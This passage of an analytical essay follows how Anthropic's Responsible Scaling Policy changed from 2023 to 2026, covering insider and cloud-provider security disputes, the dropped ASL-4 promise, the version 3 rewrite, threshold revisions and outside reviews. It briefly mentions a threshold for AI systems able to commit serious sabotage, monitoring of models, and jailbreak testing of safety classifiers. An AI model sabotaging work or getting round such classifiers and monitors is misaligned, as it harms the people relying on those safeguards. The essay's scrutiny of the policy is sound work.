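Stein-Perlman called the exclusion "dubious" because it probably applied to many insiders, and outside attackers can hack an insider. He still thought Anthropic's security was adequate for current models if the company really was protected against the groups it listed. He was using a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, on which he thought current models needed SL3 and protection against states needed SL5. According to a line from RAND's report that came up in a later debate, reducing insider threats is "a key goal" of SL3, so Anthropic had weakened its promise on one of that level's main aims.

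Stein-Perlman rated the other developers lower. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and thought it very implausible that xAI was secure against non-state attackers, as it claimed. Anthropic was the only developer that said it wanted to protect its models against states, though he did not think it was on track to do so in time.

Greenblatt did not think a temporary drop in security for Opus 4 was "that big of a deal", partly because the CBRN-3 trigger is meant to be cautious, though he guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause around 50,000 deaths a year in expectation. He was more bothered that outsiders had to trust Anthropic to rule out a breach. He accused the company of "quietly" weakening the rules, but gave it credit for publishing and explaining its changes, as it had in this case.

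The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedural commitments could have helped to settle the matter, since having the safeguards ready on time is presumably one of them. Anthropic's log of updates lists no such review up to 26 May 2026, a year after the release. A review covering May 2025 may still have taken place, because version 2.2 does not explicitly require Anthropic to publish the results. Anthropic also promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance, and the last such information in the log dates from October 2024.

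### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

The footnote caused another dispute in November 2025, this time over people who do not work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the issue in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He had sent Anthropic a similar report one or two months earlier, and he published this one on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centres. He noted that Stein-Perlman had commented publicly on the issue before him.

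Anthropic promises to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams", with no stated exception for its business partners. Amazon and Google ran Claude in their data centres, so the weights were on their machines. Habryka thought staff at either company could probably take the weights if a senior executive ordered them to. He did not think the policy exempted such an attack, because he did not count the cloud companies among the ten or so excluded groups with state-level resources, and he took the excluded "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating the policy.

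Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys Claude, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could take the weights even with an executive's backing. Habryka says Clinton answered that the 14 May change had dealt with this concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the requirement. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also wrote that the change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Anthropic had justified the change by referring to a small number of employees, but its staff were now applying the exclusion to executives at other companies.

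Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners separately by requiring Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. In Karnofsky's favour, the footnote defines the two kinds of insider by their access and does not mention who employs them. Karnofsky also cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He argued that it is natural to group everyone with authorised access together, because they are hard to guard against for similar reasons and a company has its own motives for keeping their number small. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's reading natural.

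Karnofsky then explained that he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He asked around but could not find out why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that this broader definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access.

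His narrower reading weakened Anthropic's defence. Under it, only people with authorised access are out of scope, so the requirement still covers most data-centre staff, and Habryka renewed his charge on that basis. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against those people too, though he did not know all the details and the judgement was not his to make. By then the two were disagreeing about the quality of the security, which outsiders cannot check. A commenter cited Amazon's claim that none of its staff can reach customers' data on its servers, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in it. Habryka doubted that current data centres were secure against their own operators.

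Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky thought the danger was great. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6%, and he had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically strict. Karnofsky worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought it was enough to keep out "most opportunistic attackers". That is the goal of ASL-2 security, so he was defending Anthropic's compliance with ASL-3 while believing the threat called for something closer to ASL-2.

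Habryka wanted a plain reading of the policy to be correct. He proposed explicitly exempting the major cloud providers or, failing that, replacing the word "insider" or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He had also come to think the policy was too detailed, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most. The meaning of ASL-3 security still matters under the 2026 policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

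## The promise to define the next safety level, and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's first RSP, in September 2023, described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and likewise for each later level, so that the rules for a level would be written before models reached it. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined what became of this promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Lovely, Anthropic had promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds.

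Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed the meaning of "ASL" and dropped fixed tests, but Anthropic did not mention ending the promise in that version's changelog. It ended the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, writing that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". It explained that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so a promise about "the next level" added needless complexity. It would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

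The explanation is partly reasonable, because by then the policy had separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and a model could reach one long before the other. But Anthropic could have promised to write tests in advance for each threshold without grouping them into levels. The replacement is also weaker on timing, because Anthropic reconsiders the thresholds when it upgrades, whereas the old promise required it to finish the work beforehand.

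Few readers would have noticed the change. Anthropic called version 2.1 "minor updates" in its website summary, which mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The sentence ending the promise was in the changelog at the back of the policy document.

### Lovely's charge and Anthropic's replies

Lovely accused Anthropic of releasing a model under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4, and of dropping its promise to do so without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely also corrected the article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, made much the same accusation, and an Anthropic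 employee replied that the company had defined the ASL-4 thresholds and tested the model against them.

Much of the disagreement disappears once "defining ASL-4" is broken into its parts:

- **Thresholds.** Anthropic had defined these. Version 2.2 includes CBRN-4, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 for it before ruling out a need for ASL-4.
- **Warning-sign evaluations.** Anthropic had dropped these. It still ran tests for the higher threshold, but it chose them itself at the time and had not committed to them in the policy.
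- **Safeguards.** Anthropic had not specified these, and only planned to describe them later.

Lovely was therefore right that Anthropic had not done what it promised in 2023. The spokesperson's answer also fits poorly with Anthropic's changelog, which dates the end of the promise to March 2025. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before ASL-3 took effect, so it broke no rule in force on release day. It is less clear whether Anthropic had ever promised to publish a list of ASL-4 safeguards. The phrase "define ASL-4" seems to include safeguards, but the more detailed commitment Lovely described covers only thresholds and tests.

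Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", citing a formal process that involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had designed this process itself, and that the Trust seemed to be behind on its own commitment to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, the company's website listed only four directors in total. Lovely accepted that safety plans should change with new information, but wanted a clear line between clarifying a commitment and reneging on it.

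Anthropic never defined the next level, ASL-4. In February 2026, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined". In a new policy published the same day, Anthropic stopped defining future levels. It now uses the term ASL only for protections it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

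### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's previous version, the RSP was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The current text, version 3.4, divides them as follows:

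| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Hold off well-resourced attackers, with security near RAND's SL4 |
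| AI systems able to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on monitoring | Show that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test models and safeguards harder | Security near SL4, and controls that restrain even the chief executive |

SL4 is the second-highest level on RAND's scale. The ASL-3 protections are the firmest part of Anthropic's own plan. Anthropic can change the details but promises measures that are at least as robust. For novel weapons, the plan is much less demanding than the recommendation beside it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a comparable threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 safeguards, and it could not have released a model past that threshold without them. Under version 3, it can release such a model with broader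 ASL-3 protections.

The duty to pause also became much narrower. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a rival that has not contained the risk. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

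The new policy is stricter in one respect about who decides. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report containing that argument. The old policy's footnote about rival developers did not require the Trust's approval.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document, one of which is the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It lists goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic calls "public goals" and not "hard commitments". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap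 Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. Anthropic grades itself on these goals. GovAI lists pursuing the relevant roadmap goals among Anthropic's unilateral commitments at the automated research threshold, so part of what Anthropic has promised to do at that threshold depends on goals it can revise.

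Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models as a whole, including some it uses only internally. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a long gap in its ASL-3 protections that outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models had run without the biological classifiers. The gap lasted from May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, and involved roughly 50,000 people.

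The gap arose because the traffic carried a label for internal use. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. It also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The episode is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's published safeguards were fully in place, but it also gives some support to the company's claim that regular reporting makes it more accountable.

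### Anthropic's reasons, and whether a revisable promise binds

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Third, the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described SL5, the top level on its scale, as "currently not possible".

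These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The ambiguity of the tests is the weakest of these reasons for loosening the rules. The old policy already accounted for ambiguity by requiring safeguards whenever Anthropic could not rule out the danger, and Anthropic reports that ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost. Ambiguity did hurt Anthropic's hope of persuading other companies and governments to act too. The case for the rewrite therefore depends mostly on the cost of the higher levels. Anthropic says it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.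 Admitting that it might not meet a demanding standard is more honest, though it leaves the public with a weaker promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version and had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it on similar grounds. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people had easily come to believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

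Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took the opposing view in a review of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because they will be tempted to rationalise when a release is close. He thinks it should be possible to relax rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he objects that companies change them too easily, especially when the change affects something about to happen. He now expects Anthropic to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not.

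That describes a company whose judgement matters more than its written policy. Karnofsky is right that the old policy never made revision impossible, and the ASL-3 rules did push Anthropic to build classifiers it might otherwise have built later. A promise that can be revised can still put pressure on a company, because the company must either keep it or be seen to change it. This only works if outsiders notice the change, so the omission from the March 2025 website summary matters even though it was only one line.

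### The threshold for novel weapons

Three months after the rewrite, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, says the earlier definition focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now reaches the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. It would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to do all the work, from design to release, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

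Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs, but the team still has to recruit the specialist. That help could have been enough under the earlier focus on assistance, but it falls short of the new threshold because the model has not replaced the specialist. Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable to focus mainly on models replacing scarce expertise, but he worried about considering only that route to a weapon. He had some sympathy with the idea behind the change because he worried less about a modest speed-up than about people becoming able to do what they previously could not.

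ConductAtlas reports that, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification. But in the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the change "revises our threshold" and listed minor terminology changes separately. Anthropic had settled the new definition by the time it published the Opus 4.8 card, since it explained the definition there. This alone does not show that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic also had less reason to avoid this threshold than under version 2.2, because crossing it no longer blocks a release.

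Later models have stayed between the two weapons thresholds. In August, Anthropic rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, and did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as reaching the lower threshold, which calls for ASL-3 protections. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

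### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research more often. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

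On 8 July 2026, in version 3.4, Anthropic also excluded from the threshold cases where AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue.

The cut-off date for the August Risk Report came a week later. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

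Anthropic's next step suggests that it did not move the line as its models approached it, although the dates might suggest that it did. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, and acting early makes sense when the evidence arrives late. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that this particular model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

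The consequences of the announcement are less clear. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promises to pause and its duty to get outside review apply to a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following the policy there could again have missed an important change.

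### Outside review in 2026

Under version 3, Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review for the August report. In July, Anthropic also reduced an internal check. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to the unredacted reports, but the company now has to share them with only 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

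Anthropic had nevertheless begun voluntary trials of outside review. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

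The terms of access have since improved. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

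METR had deep access and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its announcement five days later on this kind of evidence.
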